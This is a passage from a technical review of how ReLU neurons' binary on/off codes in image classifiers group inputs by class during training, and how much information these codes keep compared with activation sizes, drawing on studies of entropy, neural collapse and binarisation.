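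In untrained networks, relative entropy rose from about 0.5 in the early layers to about 1 in the late ones. Once training began, it dropped within a few updates, most in ToyNet-20 and least in ResNet-20. The networks without skip connections developed a pronounced entropy dip in their middle layers and recovered slowly. At one stage, a single code accounted for up to 25 per cent of all positions in some layers of ConvNet-20. ResNet-20 had no comparable dip and kept more of the codes it had before training, especially in the early layers.

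By the end of training, the last block of ResNet-20 had returned to nearly maximum entropy. In ConvNet-20 and especially in ToyNet-20, entropy decreased through the last block. ConvNet-20 has the same numbers of filters as ResNet-20, so the skip connections must account for their difference in entropy. ToyNet-20's smaller number of filters in the last block probably lowered its entropy further.

*On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture* (2021) gives a simpler account, in which entropy is high under random weights and decreases as the data shape the activations. The paper sorts each neuron's non-zero activation values into bins and measures their entropy, which doesn't capture whether the neuron is on. This entropy can therefore fall while the entropy of the on/off codes recovers.

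None of these entropy figures measures class grouping. If every position in the last block of ConvNet-20 had one of ten equally common codes, the entropy would be 3.3 bits, or about 15 per cent of the maximum, whether or not the codes corresponded to the ten classes. A layer at maximum entropy can still group well, since codes within a class can be similar without being identical. Taking a separate code at each position also makes class grouping harder to detect, because a patch of sky may have a similar code in a photograph of a bird and in one of an aeroplane.

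The results limit the form the grouping can take. A late layer with low entropy could have a few common codes for each class, as in Mouton and Davel's fully connected networks, which also lacked skip connections. At the level of positions, the last block of ResNet-20 has too many distinct codes for this. If its codes group by class, the groups must consist mainly of similar rather than identical codes.

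### An indicator based on differences between codes

Fernández-Hernández, Mestre and colleagues (2025), in *OUI Need to Talk About Weight Decay*, track how much codes differ between inputs during training. Their Overfitting–Underfitting Indicator (OUI) is based on the normalised Hamming distance between the layer codes of different training inputs and runs from 0 to 1. They interpret a low value as underfitting, because a network that gives all inputs similar codes behaves almost like a single linear function, and a high value as overfitting, with codes that are too specific to individual inputs.

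OUI is an indicator used to choose the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In tests with DenseNet-BC-100 on CIFAR-100, EfficientNet-B0 on TinyImageNet and ResNet-34 on ImageNet, networks whose OUI stayed within an intermediate range tended to have better validation scores. The indicator also levelled off much sooner than loss or accuracy. *OUI as a Structural Observable* (Fernández-Hernández, Mestre and colleagues, 2026) shows the DenseNet runs for seven strengths of weight decay, and the curves had separated by about 15 per cent of the way through training. *OUIDecay* (2026) uses the indicator to adjust weight decay separately for each layer of a convolutional network while it trains.

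The 2025 paper suggests that large weights make neurons' states vary more between inputs. But multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by the same positive number never changes the sign of its pre-activation, so size alone cannot have this effect. Weight decay could still affect the activation patterns by changing the balance between weights and biases, or which features the network learns.

The 2026 paper uses a formula that takes less computation. For each neuron, it counts the inputs in a batch that turn the neuron on and those that leave it off, then divides the smaller count by half the batch size. OUI is the average of these scores over the layer's neurons. A neuron that is on for six of eight inputs scores 2/4, or 0.5. In terms of the firing rate p, the score is twice the smaller of p and 1 − p, while the average distance between codes depends on 2p(1 − p). Both are highest when a neuron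 is on for half the inputs and zero when it is always on or always off.

The formula therefore depends only on how many inputs turn each neuron on, not on which ones. OUI can level off while individual codes are still changing, because a neuron can start responding to new inputs as it stops responding to others. OUI also doesn't measure whether codes group by class. Suppose a dataset has ten equally common classes. If each neuron in a layer is on for a random half of the inputs, there is no grouping. If each neuron is instead on for every input from five of the classes and for none from the other five, inputs of the same class always have identical codes. Over the whole dataset, OUI would be 1 in both cases.

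## Why training gives same-class inputs similar codes

Inputs of the same class end up with similar codes even though the loss depends only on the class scores. Much of this similarity comes from how gradient descent changes a neuron's incoming weights. An update on one example raises or lowers the neuron's pre-activation depending on the example's class. The same update also shifts the pre-activation for other examples, in proportion to how similar their incoming activations are to those of the first example.

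### One gradient step

A neuron in the penultimate layer computes z = w·a + b from the previous layer's activations a and outputs h = max(0, z). It adds v_c·h to the score of each class c, so it raises the scores of classes with a large outgoing weight v_c the most. The network converts the scores into probabilities p_c, and the usual loss is −ln p_y, where y is the true class.

Differentiating this loss with respect to h, and reversing the sign, gives the neuron's error signal:

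e = v_y − Σ p_c v_c.

A neuron's signal e is its outgoing weight to the true class minus the average of its outgoing weights, with each class weighted by its predicted probability. When e is positive, a larger activation h would reduce the loss. So e is positive for examples of classes the neuron supports and negative for the others.

If the neuron is on for the example, a gradient step with learning rate η adds ηe·a to its incoming weights and ηe to its bias. If the neuron is off, a tiny change in its weights would leave h at zero, so the gradient is zero and the example has no effect on those weights. For a second example with incoming activations a′, the step changes the neuron's pre-activation by

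Δz′ = ηe(a·a′ + 1).

The dot product a·a′ measures how similar the two examples' incoming activations are, and the 1 comes from the bias. The formula holds whether or not the neuron is on for the second example, but it doesn't include the effect of changes in earlier layers.

If the previous layer also uses ReLUs, a·a′ is never negative, so a training step on a cat that raises the pre-activation for other cats also raises it for dogs or leaves it unchanged. The classes still separate because steps on cats raise the pre-activation, steps on dogs lower it, and each step has a larger effect on inputs of its own class.

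For example, suppose the first incoming activation is typical of class A, the second is typical of class B, and the third indicates a slanted stroke, which occurs in both classes. The neuron has incoming weights (−0.1, −0.1, 0.4), no bias, and outgoing weights of 1 to class A and −1 to class B. If the whole network gives both classes a probability of 0.5, e is 1 for examples of A and −1 for examples of B. The table shows one step on all four examples with η = 0.1.

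| Example | Incoming activations | z before | Bit before | z after | Bit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (2, 0, 1) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| A2 | (2, 0, 0) | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| B1 | (0, 2, 1) | 0.2 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 2, 0) | −0.2 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |

Only A1 and B1 contribute to the step, because the neuron is off for the other two inputs. A1 adds (0.2, 0, 0.1) to the weights and B1 subtracts (0, 0.2, 0.1), so the weights become (0.1, −0.3, 0.4). The two changes to the bias cancel. The neuron was on for slanted strokes before the step and is on for class A after it. A2 had no influence on the step, but its bit changed from 0 to 1 because its incoming activations resemble those of A1. The neuron's firing rates, p in class A and q in class B, went from one half each to 1 and 0. Its contribution to the gap between the average between-class and within-class distances, (p − q)²,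 therefore rose from 0 to 1.

This works because A1 is more similar to A2 (dot product 4) than to B1 (dot product 1). If incoming activations were equally similar within and between classes, the pushes from A1 and B1 would cancel on examples like A2. The step therefore amplifies class structure already present in the previous layer's output. Backpropagation applies the same rule to earlier layers, with signals from later neurons in place of e, so those layers can develop more class structure too. The formula is exact for one layer and one step, but using it to explain the grouping after thousands of steps, with all layers changing at once, is an inference.

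The pushes also weaken as the network improves. With two classes, e equals (1 − p_y) times the difference between the outgoing weights to the true class and the other class. In the example, e would fall from 1 to 0.02 once the network gave A1 a probability of 0.99. Late in training, most of the gradient therefore comes from examples where the true class still has a low probability.

### Competition within a class

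Difficult examples can split a class. Peiffer, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2026) studied this on artificial data in *Towards Understanding The Winner-Take-Most Behavior Of Neural Network Representations*. They created 30 patterns, each with five active entries out of 500, divided them into two classes and generated examples by adding random noise. They then trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons and no biases, and tracked each pattern's average pre-activation in the neurons with the largest outgoing weights.

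Within the class that a neuron supported, patterns with higher pre-activations rose further, while those with lower pre-activations sank along with the other class. Peiffer and colleagues call this behaviour winner-take-most. Some neurons separated patterns of the same class more strongly than patterns of different classes. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) had also reported this effect.

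Their explanation combines the weaker gradients from confidently classified examples with the zero gradient from examples for which the neuron is off. From about the sixth epoch, most of the loss came from examples whose noise made them resemble the other class. These examples can lower the neuron's pre-activation for some patterns that it should support. If the neuron is on for most examples of such a pattern, their gradients counteract the drop. If it is on for only a few, the pre-activation falls, the neuron turns off for more of the pattern's examples, and fewer remain to counteract the drop. In the other class, the process corrects itself, because when the pre-activation for a pattern rises, the neuron turns on for more of its examples, and their gradients lower it again.

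Winner-take-most disappeared when Peiffer and colleagues removed the ReLU, used a single hidden neuron or reduced the noise. In all three cases, the neurons separated the two classes but ignored the patterns within them, and accuracy was only about 80 per cent. Peiffer and colleagues conclude that a network does better when different neurons handle different patterns. The accuracy figures only weakly support this, because a network without ReLUs or with a single hidden neuron is a limited classifier anyway.

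The study measured pre-activations, so we can only infer what its results imply for codes. Suppose each class has 15 patterns, half the neurons support each class, and each neuron is on only for five random patterns of its class. Two inputs with the same pattern then have identical codes. Inputs with different patterns differ in about 24 per cent of their bits if they share a class and 33 per cent if they do not. Each class therefore forms a loose group made up of several tight ones. kNN would classify such codes easily, but K-Means could have trouble finding the classes, as it did with DenseNet-28 on MNIST.

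### Training phases in simple networks

For simple enough data, theory predicts that all training inputs of a class will share a code. Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, analysed networks with one hidden layer, no biases and very small initial weights. They assumed that the angle between two inputs is less than 90° if they share a class and more than 90° if they do not. With two classes, every example that updates a neuron then raises its pre-activation for the class the neuron supports and lowers it for the other class. Examples of the other class have this effect because their error signal and their dot product with inputs of the supported class are both negative.

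Min and colleagues prove that training under these conditions has two phases. In the first, while the weights are still small, each neuron's weight vector either turns towards the average direction of one class or reaches a position where the neuron is off for every training input. After a finite time, each remaining neuron is on for every training input of one class and off for all the others, so all training inputs in a class share one code. In the second phase, once the codes already match, the activation vectors of each class converge on a single direction, although their lengths still differ.

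Random initial weights satisfy the proof's conditions with high probability when there are two classes. For more than two, the proof also requires every neuron to start fairly well aligned with one class, and it places a stricter condition on the data. Min and colleagues tested the theory on the MNIST digits 0, 1 and 2, which roughly met the angle condition after they subtracted the average digit. After training, a three-dimensional approximation reproduced the hidden activations with an error of about 0.2 per cent, compared with about 61 per cent for the raw images. This result fits the prediction of one direction per class, but it does not measure the codes themselves.

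*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) assumes that inputs of different classes already activate separate neurons when training begins. It proves that each input then keeps the same active neurons throughout training, and that updates from one class do not affect the other. This can explain why the grouping lasts during training, but it does not explain how the grouping first forms.

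When classes are similar, their codes may not move apart steadily. In *Understanding Multi-phase Optimization Dynamics and Rich Nonlinear Behaviors of ReLU Networks*, Wang and Ma (2023) studied a network with one hidden layer and fixed output weights. The training data consisted of copies of two inputs, one from each class, separated by a small angle. One input had more copies than the other. In their numerical example, the angle was 12° and the majority input appeared four times as often.

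The table follows the neurons that survive the initial phase. The last column assumes equal numbers of neurons supporting each class.

| Stage | Majority-class neurons are on for | Minority-class neurons are on for | Differing bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Both inputs | Minority input | 50% |
| Simplification | Majority input | Minority input | 100% |
| Reactivation | Majority input | Both inputs | 50% |

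During the plateau, the network assigns every input to the majority class, so its training accuracy in the example is 80 per cent. Accuracy reaches 100 per cent as the plateau ends, and the majority-class neurons then quickly turn off for the minority input. Later, the minority-class neurons all turn on for the majority input, which makes the two codes more similar again, though the network still classifies both inputs correctly. Wang and Ma saw similar phases when they added noise to the inputs. Their theory cannot explain how distances within a class shrink, because each class has only one distinct input.

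### Neural collapse and unique codes

In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho found that penultimate-layer activations become highly regular when training continues after a network classifies its training examples correctly, a pattern known as neural collapse. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) defines four parts of this pattern. The activations of each class converge on their mean, the class means become equally long and as far apart in angle as possible, the output weights align with these means, and choosing the nearest class mean gives the same prediction as the network.

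If the first part held exactly, all training inputs of a class would have the same penultimate activations and therefore the same penultimate code. The 60,000 MNIST training images would have at most ten codes in that layer, and its redundancy ratio would be above 0.999. Only the earlier layers could then make whole-network codes unique. In practice, codes within a class can differ even in the penultimate layer, for three main reasons.

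Collapse is usually only approximate, for instance because the deepest layers cannot completely reshape the activations they receive (Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed, *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, 2022). In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (2023), variation within classes fell steadily through the earlier layers and then levelled off. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) trained a vision Transformer on ImageNet with correct labels, gave each training image a random label as well, and trained one extra layer to predict that label from the network's features. The extra layer failed when the network was untrained, but with the trained network it predicted about 70 per cent of the random labels. Complete collapse would have made this impossible, because all images of a class would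 have had the same features.

Even when the activations have nearly collapsed, weakly active neurons can still switch on and off within a class. If a neuron is off for a share r of a class's inputs, its variance within that class is at least r/(1 − r) times its squared mean. As the variance shrinks towards zero, either the neuron must stop switching within the class or its mean activation must shrink towards zero too. A neuron whose mean is close to zero can keep switching while adding almost nothing to the variance.

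Activations can be very close to collapse even when inputs of the same class have unique codes. Suppose a layer has 700 neurons and there are ten classes. Each class has its own 50 neurons, which turn on only for inputs of that class, with an activation of 10. The other 200 neurons are each on for a random half of all inputs, with an activation of 0.1. The total variance within a class is 0.5, while the variance between class means is 4,500, so the activations are very close to collapse. But two inputs of the same class differ in 100 bits on average, and the chance that their codes are identical is below 10⁻⁶⁰. Inputs of different classes differ in 200 bits on average. This example does not show how many neurons in real networks behave like the 200 weakly active ones.

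The third reason applies to convolutional networks that average each channel over positions before computing class scores. Collapse includes a match between the output weights and the class means, so researchers have to measure it on the output layer's inputs, which are these averages. The codes usually come from the ReLU outputs before averaging, as in the ResNet experiments of Göring and colleagues. Averaging removes the positions that the codes record, so two images could have identical averages but very different codes. An average determines a channel's bits only when it is exactly zero, because every position must then be off. This argument follows from the order of the layers and does not show how much of the variation in real codes comes from position.

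A proof of neural collapse may not show that inputs of the same class have similar codes. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2024) proves that variation within classes collapses in certain deep networks that end with at least two linear layers. Linear layers have no on/off states. Two inputs could have different codes in the last nonlinear layer and still end up with the same activations after a linear layer removes the difference.

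Grouping does not require neural collapse either. Göring and colleagues measured all four parts of neural collapse in fully connected networks trained on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. In most of the networks, variation within classes was larger than variation between classes. Assigning each input to the class with the nearest mean was at most 60 to 70 per cent accurate, while the networks reached about 80 per cent. They report that in networks that were wide and deep enough, most training inputs still shared their code only with inputs of the same class. This measure is less informative than it appears, because it also counts inputs that share their code with no other input.

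The paper's kNN results are better evidence. In sufficiently wide and deep networks trained on CIFAR-10, kNN on the codes had an error rate within three percentage points of the network's. This test used only the last hidden layer, although the paper defines the sign code over all layers.

### How much depends on the labels?

In the gradient formula, the label affects whether a training example's push is upward or downward, and the similarity of the incoming activations determines how strongly that push affects other examples. Experiments with incorrect labels could help separate the two influences.

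In the label-noise experiment of He and colleagues, codes still grouped by digit when 30 per cent of the MNIST labels were randomised. However, at least 70 per cent of sevens kept the label seven, and the incorrect labels were presumably spread over the other digits. Early in training, the part of the average push that is specific to sevens would therefore still be about 70 per cent of its normal size. The correct labels alone could explain the grouping, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the images would produce it without them.

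He and colleagues also tried to train networks on images made of random pixels. The fully connected network for which they give figures had a training accuracy of 11.24 per cent after both 100 and 500 epochs. The network never learned the data, so the experiment does not show how learning affects codes.

Fully random labels would be a stronger test. Pictures of sevens would then push a neuron's pre-activation up about as often as down, so the gradient rule predicts little systematic grouping by digit beyond what the images themselves provide. The network could still learn the labels, because each example usually affects its own pre-activations more than other examples' pre-activations. The codes in its late layers might then group by the assigned labels instead.

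*Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks* (2018) provides indirect evidence. The study trained 60 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels, up to 100 per cent. It then approximated the activations for batches of a single class as combinations of a few non-negative patterns. Approximating the deep layers' activations took more patterns as the share of random labels rose, which suggests that these layers' responses varied more within a class. However, the method uses real-valued activations, so it does not measure the distance between codes.

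*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that when labels are completely random, specialisation in the later layers worsens the problem of inactive ReLUs. Inactive neurons can make all the codes in a layer more similar, even if the codes don't group by content or label. A direct test of grouping would therefore have to correct for firing rates, then compare code distances between images with similar content to those between images with the same assigned label.

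A network can fit nearly all its training labels with much less similarity between same-class codes than usual. When Göring and colleagues penalised this similarity, a network with eight layers of 1,024 neurons still reached 97 per cent training accuracy on SVHN, although its test accuracy fell to about 40 per cent. This suggests that the usual grouping comes from the way gradient descent fits the labels rather than from any requirement of the loss.

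Some grouping by class also appears in networks trained without labels. *Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding* trained a network on a tenth of CIFAR-10 to give different images distinct codes that remained predictable when the images were cropped, flipped or recoloured. Searching for images of the same class with the resulting 128-bit codes gave a mean average precision of 40.5 per cent. A random ordering would score about 10 per cent, since the ten classes are equally common. Two other label-free methods, SimCLR and MoCo-v2, scored 34.2 and 32.3 per cent.

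These bits are the signs of the outputs of a small network attached for training, not the states of ReLU neurons. The choice of alterations also adds some human knowledge about the classes, since a cropped or recoloured horse is still a horse. Even so, the result shows that visual similarity can produce some class grouping in binary codes when training uses no labels.

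## What the bits keep and lose compared with activation sizes

A ReLU neuron's activation determines its bit, so a layer's code contains no information that the layer's activations lack. The code can still group inputs differently, because a change from 0 to 0.1 flips a bit, but a change from 1 to 50 does not. In some trained networks, late-layer bits classify almost as well as the activations, while in others discarding the sizes lowers accuracy by many percentage points. It is still unclear whether the bits are better than any other binary summary of the same activations.

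### Nearest neighbours on CIFAR

Srivastava and colleagues compared kNN on codes with kNN on real values for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. They used the penultimate layers of maxout networks and averaged the error rates over five runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|
| Network itself | 9.94% | 34.49% |
| kNN on activations | 9.63% | 37.54% |
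| kNN on pre-activations | 10.11% | 41.37% |
| kNN on codes | 11.36% | 43.63% |

Using codes instead of activations raised the error rate by 1.73 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 6.09 points on CIFAR-100. The relative increases were similar, at 18 and 16 per cent. Srivastava and colleagues mention smaller increases of 1.25 and 2.26 points, but those compare the codes with pre-activations.

These codes come from maxout networks, not ReLU networks, and mark which unit in each group has the largest pre-activation. The group outputs only that pre-activation, so groups with pre-activations (3, 1) and (1, 3) both output 3, but their codes are 10 and 01. Neither the code nor the output determines the other, so the code is not a coarser version of the activations. The codes alone were enough to classify 88.64 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, even though the next layer never receives them.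 This argument does not apply to ReLU networks, where the activation always determines the bit.

kNN made more errors with the pre-activations than with the activations, even though the pre-activations determine both the activations and the codes. A kNN test therefore measures only the class information that a classifier can use by comparing distances, and numbers unrelated to class can make those distances less useful.

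### Linear classifiers at each layer

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, tested bits that record whether each ReLU output is positive. They took features from AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, and trained linear classifiers on them to recognise the 20 object classes in the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs. They then replaced every positive feature with 1 and trained the classifiers again. The scores are mean average precision.

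| Layer | Positive features | Score with sizes | Score with bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 87.5% | 25.1 | 17.7 |
| Convolutional 2 | 44.5% | 45.3 | 43.0 |
| Convolutional 3 | 31.8% | 50.7 | 47.2 |
| Convolutional 4 | 32.0% | 54.5 | 51.5 |
| Convolutional 5 | 27.7% | 65.6 | 60.8 |
| Fully connected 6 | 16.1% | 71.7 | 71.5 |
| Fully connected 7 | 21.6% | 74.1 | 73.7 |

Agrawal and colleagues call the loss negligible. That is fair for the two fully connected layers, where the differences are about as large as the variation between runs, but less so for the fifth convolutional layer, where keeping only the bits lowered performance by 4.8 points. Keeping only the largest value in each channel, which discards position instead of size, lowered that layer's performance by 3.1 points.

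The first layer loses the most, partly because so many of its features are positive. Agrawal and colleagues read this layer after max-pooling, so a feature is positive if the filter responded anywhere in a small window. A bit that is on 87.5 per cent of the time can carry at most 0.54 bits of information. The same limit is about 0.85 bits for the fifth convolutional layer but only 0.64 for the sixth layer, which is fully connected and lost almost nothing. So the proportion of positive features cannot fully explain why the fully connected layers lose so little.

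### Bits for unfamiliar faces

Bits can also separate classes that were absent from training. In *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust*, Sun, Wang and Tang (2014) trained a network called DeepID2+ on about 290,000 photographs of 12,000 people. They tested it on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which has 6,000 pairs of photographs of people who were not in the training set. The task is to decide whether the two photographs in a pair show the same person.

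The features came from the network's top hidden layer of 512 neurons. Sun and colleagues compared them using Joint Bayesian, a method that learns how features vary within and between people. They trained it on 2,000 people who appeared in neither the network's training data nor the test data. They also compared the binary codes by plain Hamming distance.

| Features and comparison | One network | 25 networks combined |
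|---|---|---|
| Real-valued, Joint Bayesian | 98.70% | 99.47% |
| Binary, Joint Bayesian | 97.67% | 99.12% |
| Binary, Hamming distance | 96.45% | 97.47% |

The first two rows both use a learned comparison, so the difference between them shows the effect of discarding activation sizes. For one network, accuracy falls by only about one percentage point, but errors rise from about 78 to 140 out of 6,000. Giving every bit equal weight raises errors further, to about 213. Sun and colleagues do not report results for a plain distance on the real-valued features, so the table cannot show how much the sizes would help without a learned comparison.

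DeepID2+ may be an unusually favourable case. Its training penalised distance between the features of two photographs of the same person, and features of different people that were too close together. An ordinary classifier has neither penalty. DeepID2+'s neurons were also on for about 57 per cent of images on average, so the typical bit could carry far more information than one in AlexNet's sparse late layers.

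### Running the rest of the network on bits

Each test so far fitted a new classifier to the bits or compared them directly. A replacement test instead feeds the bits to the network's own later layers, which were trained on real-valued activations. High accuracy shows that those layers can use the bits as they are. Low accuracy could mean either that the bits lack the necessary information or that they contain it in a form the later layers cannot use.

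In *On-Off Pattern Encoding and Path-Count Encoding as Deep Neural Network Representations*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2024) report running this test on one layer at a time in 2020. They set all the active neurons in a layer to one common value, chosen to preserve the layer's overall scale, so activations of (0, 4, 1, 1) would become (0, 2, 2, 2). Because they did no retraining, they treat the resulting accuracy as a lower bound on the information in the bits.

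They plot the accuracy for each layer without listing the figures, but they describe the main patterns:

| Network | Earlier layers | Last layer tested |
|---|---|---|
| Five convolutional layers, MNIST | Above 90% at the first layer, lower in the middle | Above 90% |
| Five convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | Lower in the middle | Close to the original accuracy |
| VGG16, ImageNet | Rises and falls from layer to layer | Much of the information remains |

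(For MNIST, they describe the first and last layers' bits as holding more than 90 per cent of the information needed, which appears to refer to accuracy.)

In the two small networks, accuracy was lowest where the largest share of neurons was on. This is consistent with AlexNet's first layer, where bits that were nearly always on did poorly. The high accuracy in the first MNIST layer may be due to the images. The small networks had no biases, so if black pixels have the value zero, a first-layer neuron stays off wherever its patch of the image is completely black. The bits would then trace the shape of the digit.

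Wu, Lin and Tang (2015), in *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers*, separated the two possible reasons for low accuracy. They binarised the last hidden layer of three trained ReLU networks and measured accuracy with the original output layer, then retrained the output layer on the bits and measured accuracy again.

| Dataset | Original accuracy | Bits, original output layer | Bits, retrained output layer |
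|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.11% | 95.38% | 98.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.40% | 38.04% | 62.39% |
| ImageNet | 56.66% | 53.67% | 54.06% |

On CIFAR-10, replacing activation sizes with bits lowered accuracy by 37 points, and retraining the output layer recovered 24 of them. Most of the loss therefore occurred because the original output layer could not use the bits, not because the bits lacked information. The remaining 13 points are the loss for a linear classifier trained on the bits, and a more flexible classifier might recover some of them. On ImageNet, the original output layer already used the bits nearly as well as the retrained one.

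The CIFAR-10 result is much worse than the one Jung and colleagues describe for their last convolutional layer. The two experiments do not necessarily conflict, because the networks differed and Wu and colleagues do not mention rescaling the bits. The results do show that late-layer bits do not perform well in every ReLU classifier.

Binarising every layer at once reduced accuracy far more, to 18.15 per cent on CIFAR-10 and to 0.1 per cent on ImageNet, which is chance level for a thousand classes. Even when Wu and colleagues binarised the CIFAR-10 network one layer at a time and retrained the layers after it, accuracy reached only 45.48 per cent.

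Wu and colleagues also trained networks with an activation function that gradually approached a step from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, the fully binary version reached 72.14 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.40 per cent for the ordinary network. The architecture can therefore represent most of the necessary information in bits, but ordinary ReLU training left much of it in the activation sizes.

### Sizes as a guide to importance

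Bits can preserve details that have little to do with class. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a separate network for each layer of AlexNet to reconstruct images from that layer's features. They then set all the positive features to one value, keeping the norm of the feature vector the same. This hardly changed the quality of reconstructions from the two fully connected hidden layers, especially the earlier one. The reconstructions were blurry even with the full activations, but they preserved colours and the approximate positions of objects.

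They also removed half of the active features before binarising the rest. Removing a random half made the reconstructions much worse, while removing the half with the smallest activations made them only slightly worse. The sizes therefore helped identify which bits mattered, even though the reconstruction network hardly needed the exact values.

AlexNet's training used dropout in these layers. Dosovitskiy and Brox found that the binary code appeared only with classification training and dropout. The autoencoders they trained to reproduce their input were very sensitive to the same changes. A plausible explanation is that dropout makes later layers rely less on the exact value of any one neuron, which could also explain why these layers lost so little in Agrawal and colleagues' experiment. But the autoencoders also had a different training goal, so the comparison does not isolate the effect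 of dropout.

Discarding some of the size information can be compatible with better detection of out-of-distribution inputs. In *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022) modified the 2,048 averaged features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each image, they set the lowest 65 per cent of the features to zero and gave the rest the same value, chosen to preserve the original total. They report no noticeable loss of classification accuracy.

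The modified network was also better at detecting images from outside its training classes. With a detection threshold that accepted 95 per cent of ordinary ImageNet images, it mistakenly accepted 22.73 per cent of unfamiliar images, compared with 58.41 per cent for the same detection score on the unmodified network. A version that kept the relative sizes of the largest features did about as well, at 22.80 per cent, so the improvement did not depend on making the features binary.

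### Reusing the bits with new weights

Bits also control which parts of a network contribute to its output, and a test that treats them only as features doesn't measure this role. In *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020) separated the bits from the weights by using two networks of the same shape. One, the feature network, supplies the bits. The other, the value network, starts with new random weights and multiplies its pre-activations by those bits instead of its own.

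On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Lakshminarayanan and Singh froze the bits from a trained feature network and trained only the value network. The value network generalised as well as a standard ReLU network. Bits frozen early in the feature network's training worked less well. They conclude that the bits store almost all the information that a ReLU network learns.

The experiment shows that trained bits are enough to guide successful training of new weights. It does not show that the bits alone identify the class, because the value network also received the image and learned its weights from labelled examples.

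Their theory explains how the bits could guide training. A path runs from an input through one neuron in each hidden layer to the output, and it is active only if all its neurons are on. For a very wide value network with frozen bits, training behaves as if the similarity between two images x and x′ were

(x·x′) × (number of paths active for both images, from any one input).

In a fully connected network, the number of paths two images share is the product, over all hidden layers, of the number of neurons that are on for both images. Suppose there are three hidden layers, and each image turns on 50 of the 100 neurons in each layer. If two images of the same class share 40 active neurons per layer, they share 40³ = 64,000 paths. If two images of different classes share 30, they share 30³ = 27,000 paths. The Hamming distances are 20 and 40 bits per layer, respectively. Adding layers with the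 same overlaps would increase the ratio between the path counts but leave the ratio between the Hamming distances unchanged.

Path counts also carry information about activation sizes in some networks. Jung and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with the number of active paths reaching that neuron from the input. The counts worked better than bits on MNIST, but not on CIFAR-10 or with VGG16 on ImageNet.

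### Would any threshold produce grouped codes?

Codes that group by class may not be evidence of anything special about ReLU neurons. If the activations already separate the classes, cutting them at almost any reasonable threshold should produce codes that do too. For example, if activation vectors are 40° apart within a class and 80° apart between classes, then by the angle rule for random hyperplanes, the signs of random projections will differ in about 22 per cent of bits within a class and 44 per cent between classes. These codes group by class even though the projections have no connection to the network's neurons.

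Srivastava and colleagues reply that their codes come from the way training assigns credit to neurons, not from a "thresholding trick." The threshold of zero is built into a ReLU network, since each neuron stops both the signal and the gradient there. They acknowledge that thresholding can also produce useful codes from networks with sigmoid neurons, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1. But the threshold for those networks is somewhat arbitrary, and researchers have to find a good one by trial.

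This reply explains why zero matters in computation and training, but it does not show that cutting at zero preserves more class information than cutting elsewhere. Djurisic and colleagues used a different cutoff for each image and still kept nearly all the accuracy. Göring and colleagues found that kNN on signs also worked with other activation functions, which suggests that codes can form groups even when neurons do not switch off completely at zero.

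The autoencoder result is some evidence against the strongest version of the objection, since binarising those features did much more damage. But that experiment measured how well a fixed network could reconstruct images, not whether the codes grouped by class. The codes could have grouped reasonably well and still produced poor reconstructions.

A better test would compare the network's own bits with an equally long code made from the same activations:

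1. Record a layer's n activations for each input, and subtract each neuron's average over the training set.
2. Apply a random rotation, which preserves all distances and angles but mixes the neurons together.
3. Record the signs of the n resulting numbers, and compare these codes with the layer's own codes by kNN accuracy and by the ratio of between-class to within-class distance.

Subtracting the averages matters because ReLU activations are never negative. Without this step, all the activation vectors lie within 90° of each other, and many random hyperplanes leave nearly all of them on the same side.

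If the network's own bits grouped the classes better than the rotated codes, its choice of neurons and thresholds would preserve class information that a generic binary summary loses. Equal results would suggest that the bits are an ordinary coarse copy. The network's bits could also do worse, as in the earlier example of a nearly collapsed layer with 700 neurons, 200 of them weakly active. There, the network's codes differ in 100 bits within a class and 200 between classes. By the angle rule, the rotated codes would differ in only about 3 bits within a class and about 375 between classes, because the tiny activations barely affect the angles.

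A fair comparison requires matching firing rates as well as equal length. Random signs are on for roughly half of the inputs, whereas the neurons in AlexNet's sixth layer are on for only 16 per cent, so each neuron's bit can carry less information. A second version should shift the thresholds of the rotated code to match the layer's firing rates. Keeping the original neurons but moving their thresholds away from zero would then show whether any advantage comes from the zero threshold or from the directions the neurons have learned.

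None of these studies reports the rotated-sign test. The closest comparison is the image search in which DiffHash beat the network's own codes. But DiffHash learned its projection from labelled pairs, so that result does not show how a random rotation would perform.

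## Grouping by broader and narrower concepts, in images and text

ImageNet labels pugs and beagles separately, and the training loss penalises confusing a pug with a beagle as much as confusing a pug with a moving van. If the codes of pugs and beagles are still unusually close, the codes group by a broader concept than the labels. Codes can also group by a narrower concept, such as by separating pugs indoors from pugs outdoors.

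One activation pattern can reflect several levels of grouping. Suppose a layer has 300 neurons. The first 100 are on for all animals and off for all vehicles. Each kind of thing (dogs, birds, vans) turns on its own random half of the second 100, and each class within a kind turns on its own random half of the last 100.

| Pair of images | Differing bits, on average |
|---|---|
| Two pugs | 0 |
| Pug and beagle | 50 |
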